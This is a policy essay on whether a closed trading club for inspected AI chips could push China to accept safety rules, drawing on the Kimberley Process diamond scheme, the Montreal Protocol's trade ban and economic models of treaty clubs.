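# Could a trading club for certified AI chips exclude China?

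## Certified diamonds, certified chips and the idea of a closed market

Some proposals for international AI agreements would allow trade in advanced AI chips, the processors that companies use to train and run large AI models, only among states certified as following common safety rules. A precedent is the Kimberley Process, in which participating governments allow trade in rough diamonds only with other participants. Both rely on a closed market, in which states that follow the rules trade these goods only with one another.

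Suppose that the United States, Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands, home to the firms that dominate the making of AI chips, agree to sell those chips only to states whose data centres inspectors have checked. China is outside the group, either because its government refused the inspection terms or because nobody invited it. Chinese companies can therefore no longer buy from Nvidia, the American firm that designs the H200 and other leading AI chips. A diamond exporter shut out of a similar group would have almost nobody left to sell to. China, however, makes its own AI chips and is building up the suppliers needed to produce them, so it loses only the difference between what it could have bought and what it can still get. The question is whether that loss would lead the Chinese government to accept rules it would otherwise refuse.

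### The Kimberley Process

The diamond scheme grew out of failed sanctions. In 1998 the United Nations Security Council imposed sanctions on UNITA, a rebel movement in Angola, but UNITA kept funding its war by selling diamonds on the world market. In December 2000 the UN General Assembly backed the creation of a certification scheme for rough diamonds. Governments, the diamond industry and civil society groups had negotiated one by November 2002, and participating countries began applying its rules in 2003, according to the Kimberley Process website. From the start, the scheme targeted only "conflict diamonds", defined as rough diamonds that rebels or their allies use to finance a war against a legitimate government. The definition does not cover violence by a government's own forces.

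The diamond scheme relies mostly on paperwork and customs work. An exporter brings a parcel of rough diamonds to a government office, which issues a certificate for that one shipment. The parcel travels in a tamper-resistant container. The importing authority requires the certificate and sends back a confirmation with the certificate number, the carat weight and the names of the importer and exporter. Governments also exchange production and trade figures, which may help them spot anomalies, such as a country exporting far more than it mines.

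Certification would achieve little if a dealer could route uncertified stones through a country that ignored the rules, so the scheme also bans trade with non-participants. Its core document, the *Kimberley Process Certification Scheme* (2008), in the copy annexed to European Union law, states that each participant should ensure that "no shipment of rough diamonds is imported from or exported to a non ...". The ban covers all rough diamonds traded with outside countries, including conflict-free ones.

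That undertaking is worded with "should", and the document is a set of recommendations that participants enforce by passing their own laws, with penalties for offenders. The scheme has no police of its own, so it relies on customs officers in places such as Antwerp or Dubai to stop uncertified parcels under national law. The ban also needed an exception from world trade rules. When the World Trade Organization took up a waiver for the scheme, the jewellery trade magazine JCK explained that a government may not refuse goods from one trading partner that it accepts from another. A chip club would need its own way around that rule.

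Participants decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. In November 2025 they debated a wider definition of conflict diamonds for five days at their annual meeting and ended in deadlock, because Western countries wanted it to cover state forces and many African producers did not. When the next meeting opened in New Delhi on 30 November 2026, the head of the industry's World Diamond Council was still asking for "a decision on two words", according to IDEX Online's *WDC Chief*. The consensus rule has no exception for a participant whose own conduct is under discussion. The British government complained in its *UK statement following Kimberley Process Plenary in Dubai* (2024) that Russia had used the rule to block debate about how its war against Ukraine affected the diamond trade. Britain is not neutral in that dispute, but the rule as worded would allow such a block.

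The written rules for enforcement against a participant are mild. The *Kimberley Process Certification Scheme* provides for dialogue, requests for information, and review missions that require the consent of the country under review. Its compliance provisions contain no expulsion procedure, although the scheme removed the Republic of Congo in 2004.

The Kimberley Process is formally open on a "global, non-discriminatory basis" to any applicant willing and able to meet its requirements. It has 60 participants representing 86 countries (the European Union counts as one participant) and over 99% of the global trade in rough diamonds, according to its *Information for Business*. Its *List of Participants* (2026) includes China, the United States and Russia but not Taiwan, although a note beneath the list records that the "rough diamond-trading entity of Chinese Taipei" has also met the minimum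 requirements. Taiwan's status is a minor diplomatic matter for the diamond trade, but a chip club could hardly treat it as minor.

### AI chips and the firms that make them

An AI chip is a processor built for training or running large AI models, such as Nvidia's H200 or the Ascend chips made by the Chinese company Huawei. A large model consists of a long list of numbers, called weights, and the hardware has to do multiplications and additions with a great many of them to produce even one word of an answer. AI chips are fast because they do thousands of these operations at once.

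One chip is still far too little, most obviously because it doesn't have enough memory. The H200 has 141 gigabytes and Nvidia's newer B300 has 288, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), a guide from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. A model with a trillion weights, each stored in two bytes, fills 2,000 gigabytes, so holding it in memory takes fifteen H200s or seven B300s. Serving many users at once requires more copies of the model. Training needs even more chips, because the developer adjusts the weights over and over using enormous quantities of text, and can finish in a reasonable time only by spreading the work over thousands of chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), by Scher and Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives 5,000 chips as an example of a small-to-medium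 amount. The capacity that all these chips supply, whether their user owns or rents them, is called compute. Because quantity matters so much, a government that knows how many AI chips another state has also knows something about what that state can build.

Few goods depend on as few producers as AI chips do. Four American companies, Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, lead in design, the first stage of production. MacroPolo's *AI Chips Supply Chain Map*, an undated overview, puts the American share of design and related software at 85% and the Chinese share at 5%, with Huawei's design arm HiSilicon among the emerging Chinese firms.

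To make chips, a factory has to use light to print circuits onto a disc of silicon called a wafer. It does this with lithography machines, the most advanced of which use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, whose very short wavelength allows very fine patterns. ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only company that sells EUV machines.

Fabrication is the long sequence of printing, etching and depositing that turns a blank wafer into logic, the part of the chip that does the arithmetic. Epoch AI estimates that the Taiwanese company TSMC controls about 90% of the world's most advanced capacity. Samsung and Intel also run advanced factories, but I-Connect007's *AI Competition Turns into a Supply Chain Arms Race*, citing the market researcher TrendForce, describes both as behind TSMC in the 3-nanometre generation to which AI chips are now moving.

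An AI chip's logic sits idle when it has to wait for data, so each chip carries high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory placed beside the logic to supply it with data quickly. The only significant makers of HBM are SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. Memory has also become the most expensive part of the chip, rising from about half of component costs at the start of 2024 to about two-thirds by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI.

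The last step is packaging, in which a manufacturer mounts logic and memory together on a thin layer of silicon wiring, because ordinary packaging cannot fit enough connections. The leading chips rely on a TSMC process called CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), and TSMC essentially controls the capacity for it, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components*.

Supply was not equally tight at each of these steps in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the four big American designers took over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging and high-bandwidth memory but only about 12% of its advanced logic. Most advanced logic went into phones, computers and other products. Epoch's later guide puts the designers' share of packaging somewhat lower, at 80 to 85%, once TSMC had expanded. Other AI chip makers could in principle outbid a phone maker for logic, but little memory or packaging was available to them at any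 price.

Members of a trading club could therefore withhold memory, packaging services or lithography machines as well as finished chips. A ban on finished chips affects a buyer at its next order. A ban on lithography machines does little to a factory that already has them, but it limits the factories that a country can equip in later years.

### Certified compute and the other terms

A Kimberley certificate covers a diamond's past. Once a parcel of diamonds has arrived with valid papers, nobody needs to monitor the buyer, because the buyer's use of the stones won't finance a rebellion. With an AI chip, the concern is how it will be used later. An H200 can run a translation service one year and help to train a dangerous model the next, and it can be moved to another building in between. A certificate issued at the border would therefore go out of date, and a club would have to keep checking.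 Certified compute means AI chips and data centres whose location and use have been checked against agreed rules, in a state certified as enforcing those rules.

Scher and Thiergart describe two ways of checking location. Inspectors can visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure that none leaves. This could begin at once if governments let the inspectors in. Alternatively, the chip or a second processor attached to it can exchange signals with servers at known places, and the delay of the reply limits how far away the chip can be. That method needs no visit to the host country, but it fails if someone extracts the secret key with which the chip signs its replies. Checking what the chips are used for is harder. An operator might keep a register of everything its chips have done, and a verifier might re-run a sample of the work in a data centre that both sides trust.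 Most of the techniques Scher and Thiergart survey would need years of research before anyone could rely on them. They still prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, partly because the supply chain is so narrow.

The states that would rely on such checks form a trading club, a group that trades a regulated good among its members and refuses to trade it with anyone else. An outsider is a state that has not joined or that the members have removed. Members practise outcasting when they use this refusal to make a state follow a rule. Outcasting enforces rules by denying the violator the benefits of cooperation, without using force.

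A state outside the club can still get compute by producing chips itself, renting capacity abroad or smuggling. Together these make up its outside supply. Renting is possible because of remote access, which lets an engineer in one country use chips in another party's data centre over a network without importing any. Smuggling is one form of diversion, the movement of a controlled good to a buyer or a use that the rules forbid. The cost of exclusion is what an outsider loses by having only its outside supply instead of access to the club's market. The cost of complying is what a state gives up by accepting the club's rules and inspections. It may be the larger of the two for a government that regards its data centres as military secrets.

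A club also differs from an export control, a national rule that requires a licence to send specified goods or technology abroad. One government can impose an export control alone and need not offer buyers a way to earn an exemption. Club members would probably use export controls to carry out their agreement, much as Kimberley participants use their customs laws.

### Three kinds of outsider

States excluded from the club can be in very different positions. An expelled member accepted the rules and then broke them. Its exclusion is a penalty, and it can expect to return if it puts the matter right, as the Republic of Congo did in 2007. The threat of expulsion matters most before any breach, while the member still has access and can weigh what it would lose.

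A state that declines to join the club has broken no promise, because it never agreed to the club's rules. Members can make staying out expensive in the hope that the state will change its mind, but it is less clear whether this counts as enforcing a rule. The state can end its exclusion by accepting the same terms as the members.

An uninvited state could adopt every rule and open every data centre to inspection, and its companies would still be unable to buy certified chips. Exclusion may weaken such a state or slow it down, but it gives the state no reason to comply. On paper, the entry clause of the Kimberley Process prevents a state that meets the rules from being excluded in this way.

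A country that declines to join a chip club may in effect have been excluded. The founders might declare the club open to all and then write inspection terms they know one government will reject. One test of the club's openness is whether the founders submit their own data centres to the same inspections.

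## How exclusion worked in the diamond trade

### The Republic of Congo

The Republic of Congo's expulsion from the Kimberley Process is the best documented. Africa Confidential's *Caught out* reports that the country mined only about 50,000 carats a year but exported between four and five million. Its capital, Brazzaville, lies across the river from the Democratic Republic of the Congo, the world's fifth-largest diamond producer by value in 2003.

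Its government had joined the scheme in 2003 by passing the required regulations. The entry criteria covered only the rules on paper, as the campaign group Global Witness pointed out in 2004, so nobody checked whether the government enforced them. The scheme had no regular way of checking on participants until they agreed to voluntary peer review in October 2003.

A South African-led review team visited the Republic of Congo from 31 May to 4 June 2004, with the government's consent. The country's exports were "approximately 100 times greater than its estimated production", the team wrote in a confidential report that the Associated Press obtained and Balint-Kurti described in *Smuggled African diamonds entering market through UAE and Switzerland, investigators say*. The team concluded that almost all the diamonds had entered the country without papers. The authorities had then certified them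 as locally mined, so the country's place in the scheme was helping smugglers sell their stones as legitimate.

Most shipments went through Switzerland or the United Arab Emirates, avoiding the stricter controls in Antwerp. Swiss officials had noticed that the declared values were far too low, averaging 98 cents a carat against a market average of $75.90, but they told the Associated Press that they could not refuse diamonds that arrived with correct certificates. The Republic of Congo's government insisted that all the diamonds came from its own mines.

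On 9 July 2004 the scheme's chair, Tim Martin of Canada, issued a new list of participants that left out the Republic of Congo. The scheme had no formal expulsion procedure, but removing the country from the list of permitted trading partners in effect expelled it. Each participant then had to apply the change in its own law. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EC) No 1459/2004* (2004) made the change for the whole European Union, including Belgium, but it took effect only on 17 August, more than five weeks after the chair issued the list.

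*Congo Suspended From World* (Balint-Kurti, 2004) reported that removal closed two markets to the Republic of Congo: Belgium, the centre of the diamond trade, and the United States, which bought two-thirds of the world's diamonds. Officials in Brazzaville called the decision arbitrary. Within a month, however, the mines minister told parliament that the country had suspended all diamond exports, and the president promised to rid the trade of smugglers. The minister put the lost taxes at up to 400 million CFA francs ($736,000) a year, according to *RoC Bows to Kimberly Ruling, Halts Diamond Exports* (Golan, 2004).

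That is a small sum for a government to lose. The country had declared diamond exports of $53.8 million for April 2003 to May 2004, so the treasury was collecting less than 2% of their value. Traders, and any officials who shared in the smuggling, presumably lost much more. Complying also required little of the state, which mainly had to stop certifying other countries' diamonds. The case is therefore weak evidence of whether exclusion would sway a government with strong reasons to resist.

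Even so, the country stayed out for more than three years. To return, it had to revise its legislation, strengthen its internal controls and obtain an independent estimate of its production. These conditions appear in the scheme's 2007 annual report, circulated as the United Nations' *Letter dated 13 November 2007 from the Head of the Delegation* (2007). Other governments could check future exports against the production estimate. Britain had said soon after the expulsion that it would consider requests for technical help (Hansard, 2004).

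The last documents arrived early on 8 November 2007, the final day of the annual meeting in Brussels, according to The Namibian's *Congo readmitted to Kimberley Process against blood diamonds*. The Kimberley Process (2007) officially announced Congo's readmission in a single sentence of its communiqué that day.

### The leak through Lebanon

Some diamonds still left the Republic of Congo while it was expelled. Global Witness (2005) found US$156 million of rough diamond imports from the country in Lebanese customs data, $90 million in February 2005 and $66 million in March. A Lebanese official confirmed the diamonds' origin but said that someone had artificially inflated their value and that an investigation was under way.

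The official may have been right about the value. The March entry was for exactly $66,000,000, and the two-month total was nearly three times what the Republic of Congo had declared for the fourteen months before its removal, although the country had undervalued at least some of those earlier exports. Although the customs data are poor evidence of how much the trade was worth, they are good evidence that it continued.

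This trade broke no Kimberley rule. The scheme's ban on dealing with outsiders covers only each participant's own imports and exports. Belgium, as a participant, had to turn away diamonds from the Republic of Congo, but Lebanon was outside the scheme at the time and had no such duty. Participants had admitted Lebanon by mistake before it passed the necessary law, and suspended it in spring 2004.

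Global Witness also found an earlier shipment, worth $15 million, from the Republic of Congo to Lebanon in May 2004. That shipment broke the rules because the Republic of Congo was still a participant and Lebanon was already suspended. By February 2005 the rules allowed the same trade, because expulsion had released the Republic of Congo from its obligations.

Lebanon's pending application to rejoin created a further risk. While the country was outside the scheme, its dealers could not lawfully send their stones on to Antwerp or New York. But once its government could issue certificates, they might be able to pass off diamonds from the Republic of Congo as legitimate stock. Global Witness urged the participants to keep Lebanon out until it had declared its stock of rough diamonds and explained the imports, which the group called on the Lebanese authorities to seize.

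Lebanon returned to the Kimberley Process in less than two months. A notice from the chair readmitted it as of 20 September 2005, according to the European Commission regulation that updated the European list. The Kimberley Process' *Final Communique 2005 Moscow* (2005) also recorded its return. Readmission closed the outlet for diamonds from the Republic of Congo, because Lebanon again had to refuse them, but it did not by itself address the stones that dealers had already bought.

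An outsider's diamonds could also reach the market through a participant. Côte d'Ivoire was under a UN embargo because rebels there were mining diamonds, and UN experts suspected that smugglers were taking the stones out through Ghana, a participant. Ghana stayed in the scheme but accepted technical help and monitoring of its exports. To tell the stones apart, the scheme's experts worked out a "footprint" for each country, the typical mix of sizes among the diamonds it produced.

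The scheme claimed in its 2007 report that certification had lowered the price of illicit diamonds relative to legitimate ones and made dealing in them riskier. It gave no figures for the price gap and was assessing its own success. The effect is plausible, though, so an outsider who can smuggle may lose only part of each stone's price.

### Venezuela, Zimbabwe and the Central African Republic

Participants have used softer measures in other cases. Venezuela had ignored the scheme's requirements for years, and Global Witness called for its expulsion in October 2007, but participants chose to negotiate. The Venezuelan government agreed to receive an inspection early in 2008, then withdrew from the scheme later that year. It did not return until 2016, so being outside the legal market did not quickly change its policy.

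In Zimbabwe, participants restricted exports from one diamond field but kept the country in the scheme. Soldiers had killed informal miners at the Marange field in 2008 while taking control of it. The definition of conflict diamonds did not cover such killings, so participants had to act on other grounds, chiefly smuggling and weak controls. From November 2009 they required outside supervision of exports from Marange, while Zimbabwe's other mines kept trading as before. Two years later they agreed to let exports from approved Marange mines resume. Global Witness, which had helped bring about the scheme, left it the following month.

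The Central African Republic was suspended for longer. Participants suspended it in 2013 after rebels overthrew its government, over concerns that diamonds were funding rebel violence. They decided this by written procedure, and the Kimberley Process' *CAR Administrative Decision* (2013) names nineteen supporters, including the United States, the European Union and Russia. Participants allowed exports to resume from approved zones in July 2015 and restored full participation in November 2024, as Jeweller's *Welcome back* reported. The illicit trade outlasted the suspension, and News India Times' *India champions Diamond Trade and fairer rules at UN* (2026) still named the country as a place where diamonds finance armed groups.

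These suspensions protected the certificate's reputation even where they did little to change conduct. A dealer in Antwerp could be somewhat more confident that a certified parcel did not come from a rebel mine. But the Central African government could not have stopped the rebels' trade by deciding to comply, because it did not control the mines.

### Why participants could not act on Russia

Russia is a much larger producer. It mined about 37.3 million carats in 2024, roughly 35% of the reported world total, and the Russian state owns part of Alrosa, the country's largest diamond mining company.

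Participants were lenient with Russia from early on. In October 2004, three months after the expulsion of the Republic of Congo, the campaign groups Global Witness and Partnership Africa Canada complained that Russia was not supplying the required statistics. They argued in Global Witness' *Major Diamond Player in Non-Compliance with Worldwide Agreement* (2004) that without this data the scheme could give no assurance that diamonds in the shops were conflict-free. Withholding statistics is a lesser offence than certifying smuggled stones, but other governments need the figures to detect smuggling. Russia became chair of the scheme in 2005.

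After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, Ukraine, the European Union, Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States proposed discussing the war at a June meeting in Botswana and considering whether to widen the definition of conflict diamonds to cover state actors. A draft agenda of 20 May set aside an hour for the subject, but the item then disappeared, according to BusinessLIVE's *Russia blocks effort to redefine ‘conflict diamonds’ at Botswana meeting* (2022). Russia had objected, with support from Belarus, Mali, Kyrgyzstan and the Central African Republic, as Mining Weekly's *Civil society group flays diamond watchdog over Russia stalemate* reported. The Central African government was still under restrictions that Russia had supported in 2013.

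Ministers from five of the countries behind the proposal wrote to the chair before the annual meeting that November, and some questioned whether Russia's conduct was compatible with active membership. Several countries again opposed a debate. Under the consensus rule, their opposition was enough to keep it off the agenda, as Engineering News' *World Diamond Council proposal breaks Kimberley Process ratification impasse* explained.

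Delegates then spent hours arguing about how the communiqué should refer to the request. Rapaport's *Kimberley Process Rejects Efforts to Put Russia on Agenda* (2022) quoted the final text, which recorded "divergent opinions" on whether the letters fell within the scheme's mandate. The letters appeared in an annex. At a later annual meeting, Russia and others blocked any mention of the attempt to hold a discussion, and the meeting ended without a communiqué, according to the UK government's *Russia blocks discussions at Kimberley Process Plenary*.

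Meirovich (2024) reported in *EU Blasts KP Chair's Comments, Plenary's Lack of Progress* that the subject was still off limits in 2024, after the European Union and the G7 had acted outside the scheme to ban Russian diamonds. The European Union's diplomatic service made the same complaint a year later in *Kimberley Process* (EEAS, 2025).

The review team had found that the Republic of Congo was breaking the existing rules, while Russia's critics mainly wanted a new rule that would widen the definition of conflict diamonds. It would therefore be too simple to say that the scheme punishes weak states and spares strong ones for the same offence. But Russia had to consent to the new rule, so participants could not extend the scheme to the conduct of a major producer that objected.

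Expelling Russia would also have hurt the other participants. Diamond cutters in India and dealers in Dubai would have had to give up about a third of the world's supply, and some governments might have preferred to break the trade ban. Expelling the Republic of Congo hurt buyers much less, because most of its exports had been smuggled in from other countries, and buyers could in principle have bought those stones legally from the countries that mined them.

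### Taiwan's access without a seat

China used its position in the scheme to keep Taiwan out. Taiwan had followed the rules since 2003, but Chinese opposition prevented it from becoming a participant, according to Taipei Times' *Taiwan granted observer status in diamond initiative* (2007). Taiwanese representatives at first attended the annual meetings as members of the World Diamond Council, the industry's body. Taiwan became an observer in its own right in 2007, with help from the European Union.

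Taiwan could trade throughout. The European Union's 2004 list of participants included Taiwan under its World Trade Organization name, the Separate Customs Territory of Taiwan, Penghu, Kinmen and Matsu. The scheme's own list mentions Taiwan only in the note about Chinese Taipei. In 2024 Chinese Taipei recorded 24 import certificates and 7 export certificates, out of more than 34,000 of each worldwide (Kimberley Process, 2025).

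A chip club could use the same formula to give Taiwan access to the market without settling whether it is a state. Taiwan had few diamonds at stake, so it lost little by having no say in the diamond scheme's decisions. But it would be the chip club's main manufacturer, and its government would have to enforce export rules it had no vote on. China could insist on that arrangement if it were a member. If it stayed out, the members could give Taiwan a seat, but this might make it harder for China to join later.

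### What "near-universal" means

Descriptions of the scheme often put its participants' share of global rough diamond production at 99.8%. The figure comes from the Kimberley Process website, which gave it when there were 56 participants. The same figure appears in an undated description by EDGE Funders, written when there were 45, and in the News India Times report of November 2026, when there were 60. People seem more likely to have repeated an old estimate than to have recalculated it and got the same result each time, though the newcomers may have mined very little.

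The 99.8% figure is still plausible. In 2007 the scheme estimated that Côte d'Ivoire, then the only source of conflict diamonds, produced between 100,000 and 250,000 carats a year, or 0.06% to 0.14% of the world total of 176 million. But world totals depend largely on what governments report, and smuggled stones can be counted under the wrong country, as they were in the Republic of Congo's figures. "Near-universal" therefore means that almost all known production takes place in countries that have accepted the rules, not that inspectors have traced 99.8% of the world's diamonds.

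A share of production also leaves out the buyers, whose participation made expulsion costly. Because the major importers had joined, the scheme's chair could close nearly the whole legal market with one notice. Lebanon was a useful outlet for the Republic of Congo after its removal because so few others remained. If every mining country had joined but Belgium, India and the United States had not, the Republic of Congo could have kept selling to its best customers, and no participant could have stopped those sales.

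The trade is also concentrated in a few places after the diamonds leave the mines. India cuts and polishes more than 90% of the world's diamonds, and it imported about 106 million carats of rough stones in 2025, according to IANS's *Kimberley Process plenary on global diamond trade kicks off in Delhi* (2026). Asianet Newsable's *India Strengthens Global Trade While Hosting Kimberley Process Event* (2026) reported that world production that year was below 99 million carats. Imports can exceed production because dealers sell from stock and a stone may cross the same border more than once. The United Arab Emirates, which has no diamond mines, issued about 44% of all export certificates in 2024.

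The cutters also matter because Kimberley certificates are required only for rough diamonds. An outsider with a large cutting industry could polish its own stones and sell them abroad without a certificate. The Republic of Congo had no such industry, and nearly all the world's cutters worked in countries that had to refuse its rough diamonds.

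## Why the cost of exclusion depends on who else is outside

The Republic of Congo lost most of its buyers when it lost its place in the diamond scheme. A state outside a chip club would lose suppliers instead, and the damage would depend on how many chips it could make itself or get from other states outside the club. A small model with invented numbers illustrates this.

### A model of the decision to join

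Let M be the compute a state could obtain as a member of the club, and S its outside supply. V(M) and V(S) are the values the state gets from those two amounts. The cost of exclusion is the difference between them, and the state joins if that difference exceeds C, its cost of complying:

V(M) − V(S) > C

We measure compute as a percentage of what a state could get as a member, so M is 100 for every state. We assume that an amount x is worth ten times its square root, and that the cost of complying is 30 for every state. A member's compute is then worth 100, and each extra chip adds less value than the one before, because a state puts its first chips to their most valuable uses.

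A small importer with almost no chips of its own has an outside supply of 4, which is worth 20. It would lose 80 if excluded, far more than 30, so it joins. A large producer can get 64 without the club, which is worth 80. If excluded, it would lose more than a third of its compute but only 20, or a fifth, of the value, so it stays out.

That answer depends on diminishing returns. If every chip were worth as much as the last, the producer would lose 36 if excluded, so it would join. It is uncertain which assumption fits AI better. A translation service with fewer chips can serve its most important customers first, but a government that wants the most capable model in the world may see little value in a slightly weaker one. Assuming that both states have the same cost of complying also favours the club, because a large producer with military data centres would probably put its cost well above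 30.

Whether a state does better by joining can also change over time. Suppose a third state has an outside supply of 36 when exclusion begins. It loses 40 in the first year, so a government that considered only that year would join. But if exclusion leads the state to build chip factories, its outside supply might rise to 49, 64 and then 81 over the next three years, reducing its yearly loss to 30, 20 and then 10. It would lose 100 over the four years, whereas complying would have cost 120. The state would therefore do better outside unless the factories cost it more than 20.

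This assumes the state is catching up. If the members' output doubles whenever the outsider's does, the outsider still has only 36% of what it could have had and keeps losing 40 a year.

The supply available outside the club also depends on who else is outside. Once the large producer decides to stay out, it can sell chips to the small importer. If those sales raise the importer's outside supply from 4 to 64, the importer loses only 20 from exclusion and no longer has a reason to join.

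### How membership tips

A club can also gain strength as it grows, because each new member takes a market away from the states still outside. Past a certain size, all the remaining outsiders are better off joining. Heal and Kunreuther trace this idea, called tipping, to the economist Thomas Schelling's 1971 work on segregated neighbourhoods. In Schelling's model, people move into an area if enough others like themselves already live there, so each arrival makes the next more likely.

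Scott Barrett, an economist at Columbia University, applied the idea to environmental treaties. Lecture slides from Ruhr University Bochum (2021) set out a version of his model in which members and outsiders may not trade with each other. There are N countries of equal size, and z of the others have already joined. A country that joins pays a net cost C and loses its trade with the N − z − 1 countries still outside. A country that stays out loses its trade with the z members. If each lost trading partner costs an amount g, joining pays when

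g × z − g × (N − z − 1) > C

Suppose there are ten countries, each lost trading partner costs a country 1, and the net cost of joining the club is 2. If five others have joined, a country loses five partners by staying out and four by joining. Joining saves it only 1, which is less than the cost of 2, so it stays out. If six others have joined, it loses six partners by staying out and three by joining, so it joins. Each member of a club of six has only five fellow members, so its members would leave. A club of seven would grow until it included every country.

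Getting to seven countries is difficult because the first to join lose more than they gain. Barrett (1997), in *The strategy of trade sanctions in international environmental agreements*, found that a credible threat of trade sanctions may sustain full cooperation if the treaty also has a minimum participation clause. This clause delays the obligations until enough countries have signed, so no country has to take them on before the others. If the threat works, every country joins and no trade is restricted.

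This can fail when one outsider is itself a large market. In the example with ten countries, suppose one is worth as much in trade as seven of the others and its government will not join. A small country that joins loses 7 in trade with the large one. If it stays out, it loses at most 8, which happens if all the other small countries are members. The difference is again 1, less than the cost of joining, so the club never tips.

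In *Forging a Global Environmental Agreement through Trade Sanctions on Free Riders?*, Eichner and Pethig (2015) studied a world with two groups of countries that differ in their demand for fuel and in how much pollution harms them. They found that an embargo could be unnecessary, ineffective or even counterproductive, depending partly on how much the groups differed.

A chip club would restrict its members' trade less than the trade ban in these examples. A country that sells cars or soybeans to the large outsider could keep selling them, because the club would restrict only AI chips and perhaps the equipment for making them. The country would lose those sales only if the outsider stopped buying in response.

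### The Montreal Protocol's trade ban

The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty, phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, including the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) used in refrigerators and air conditioners. Barrett (2009), in *Negotiating the Next Climate Change Treaty*, attributed the treaty's success to credible sanctions combined with well-designed ways of getting countries to comply.

The original trade rules, in the United Nations Environment Programme's (UNEP) *Article 4*, gave parties one year from the treaty's entry into force to ban imports of the controlled chemicals from non-parties. Developing-country parties also had to stop exporting the chemicals to non-parties from 1993. Richer parties could still export to non-parties, but from 1993 they could no longer subtract those exports when they calculated their own consumption, which the treaty limited, according to the treaty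 text printed in East Germany's official gazette, the Gesetzblatt der DDR (1989). Every ton they sold to non-parties therefore used up part of their own allowance. The amended *Article 4* replaced this rule with an export ban for all parties and extended the trade rules to more chemicals.

Article 4 is also meant to keep outsiders from making the chemicals themselves. Parties must discourage exports of the production technology to non-parties and refrain from new subsidies or export credits for plants and equipment that would help non-parties produce the chemicals. In the model, these clauses hold down S. A chip club that withheld lithography machines would also hold down S, but with a firmer rule.

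As an exception, the article allows the parties to permit trade with a non-party if their meeting finds that it complies fully with the control measures and it has submitted data to show this. A state can therefore keep its access by following the rules without joining, much as Taiwan does in the diamond trade.

About two dozen governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, and by 2009 every member of the United Nations had ratified it. Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* describes this growth as a case of tipping, in which each new party shrank the refrigerant market open to non-signatories until the remaining countries had little choice but to join.

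It is hard to tell how much of that growth the ban caused. If a threat persuades everyone to join, members hardly ever have to carry it out, which leaves few cases to study. Countries also had other reasons to sign. Developing countries got ten extra years to phase out the chemicals, and in 1990 the parties agreed to set up a fund to help them pay for substitutes. China joined after that agreement, in 1991, and India followed in 1992. The timing suggests that the ban alone was not enough to persuade these two very large outsiders to join.

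*Who will win the ozone game?*, a game-theoretic paper on the protocol, treats payments and sanctions together as possible conditions for stable cooperation. It argues that developing countries were in a relatively strong position to bargain over payments but failed to use it. If that is right, the trade ban had not left them desperate to join. The paper also regards one concession, the ten-year grace period, as a source of instability.

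### Nordhaus's climate club

The ozone treaty restricted trade in the chemicals it regulated and in products that contained them. *Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus, 2015) instead proposed a club whose members would each adopt a minimum price on carbon emissions and charge a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. Nordhaus wanted to solve free-riding, in which a country enjoys the benefits of other countries' emission cuts without making its own. In his simplest model, with identical countries and no penalties, an agreement is stable only if it has two or three members.

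Nordhaus tested the idea in a model of 15 regions, each of which joins if membership serves its own economic interest. In one example, the carbon price is $25 a ton, the other high-income countries have joined, and the United States is deciding whether to join. Without a tariff on outsiders, the United States is $8.2 billion a year better off staying out. With a 4% tariff, it is $44.1 billion a year better off joining, partly because it would then collect tariffs from the remaining outsiders.

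He ran the model for four carbon prices and for tariffs from zero to 10%. No region joined without a tariff. With one, participation depended heavily on the carbon price:

| Carbon price per ton of CO2 | Regions that join, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| $12.50 | All 15 at tariffs of 2% or more |
| $25 | 9 at a 1% tariff, all 15 at 2% or more |
| $50 | About 3 at a 2% tariff (no stable group), 13 at 6% |
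| $100 | About 4 at a 9% tariff (no stable group), fewer than 15 even at 10% |

The club struggles at $100 because the cost of cutting emissions rises steeply with the carbon price, while a given tariff hurts an outsider no more than before. China joined in 63% of the forty combinations with a tariff, and the United States joined in 70%. A chip club would face the same trade-off, since stricter inspections make compliance more burdensome without increasing the harm from exclusion.

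Nordhaus chose tariffs partly because small ones benefit the countries that impose them. A large importer that taxes foreign goods pushes down the price that foreign sellers receive, so members have a reason to carry out the threat. He contrasts tariffs with European sanctions on Russian energy companies, which would also hurt Europe by raising its energy prices. A ban on chip exports is more like the energy sanctions, because the members' own companies lose sales.

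His results also assume that non-members do not retaliate. Nordhaus proposed amending international trade law to authorise the club's tariffs and prohibit retaliation, but a government that had refused to join might well ignore the prohibition. Barrett and Dannenberg (2018), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, made this their main criticism. When they allowed retaliation in a simple model, only two situations remained possible. In one, every country does better by staying out whatever the others do, so the threat of tariffs is useless. In the other, a country does better by joining only if enough others join, so a country that expects the club to fail will stay out, which makes failure more likely.

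Barrett and Dannenberg then tested the more hopeful situation with volunteers in a lab. The groups did not always choose to link trade to climate policy, and some that did failed to coordinate, which in the real world could mean a trade war. The danger was smallest when the link required a majority vote and those who voted for it had to cut emissions. This rule resembles the minimum participation clause Barrett had recommended two decades earlier.

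The size of the club matters even more when outsiders can retaliate. Hagen and Schneider (2017), in *Boon or Bane?*, found that tariffs help hold a club together only above a threshold size. Below it, retaliation hurts members so much that the tariffs give them a reason to leave. The draft also cites two other economists' finding that even a trade war would not be a credible threat to the United States, because of its power in world markets. The published version, Hagen and Schneider (2021), confirmed the threshold and added that the disruption to trade could outweigh the environmental gains. According to a summary by the Berlin School of Economics, the sanctions can succeed only if both Europe and the United States are members.

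Retaliation does not always defeat the club, however. In *Can Trade Policy Mitigate Climate Change?*, Farrokhi and Lashkaripour (2025) let outsiders retaliate with tariffs and found that every country would still join if the carbon price were low enough. If the European Union and the United States founded the club, the highest price every country would accept was $53 a ton, which would cut global emissions by 18.6%. With China as a third founder, the price could rise to $89 and the cut to 28%. On these figures, a club founded without China could still bring China in, but it would have to require less of every member than a club China helped found.

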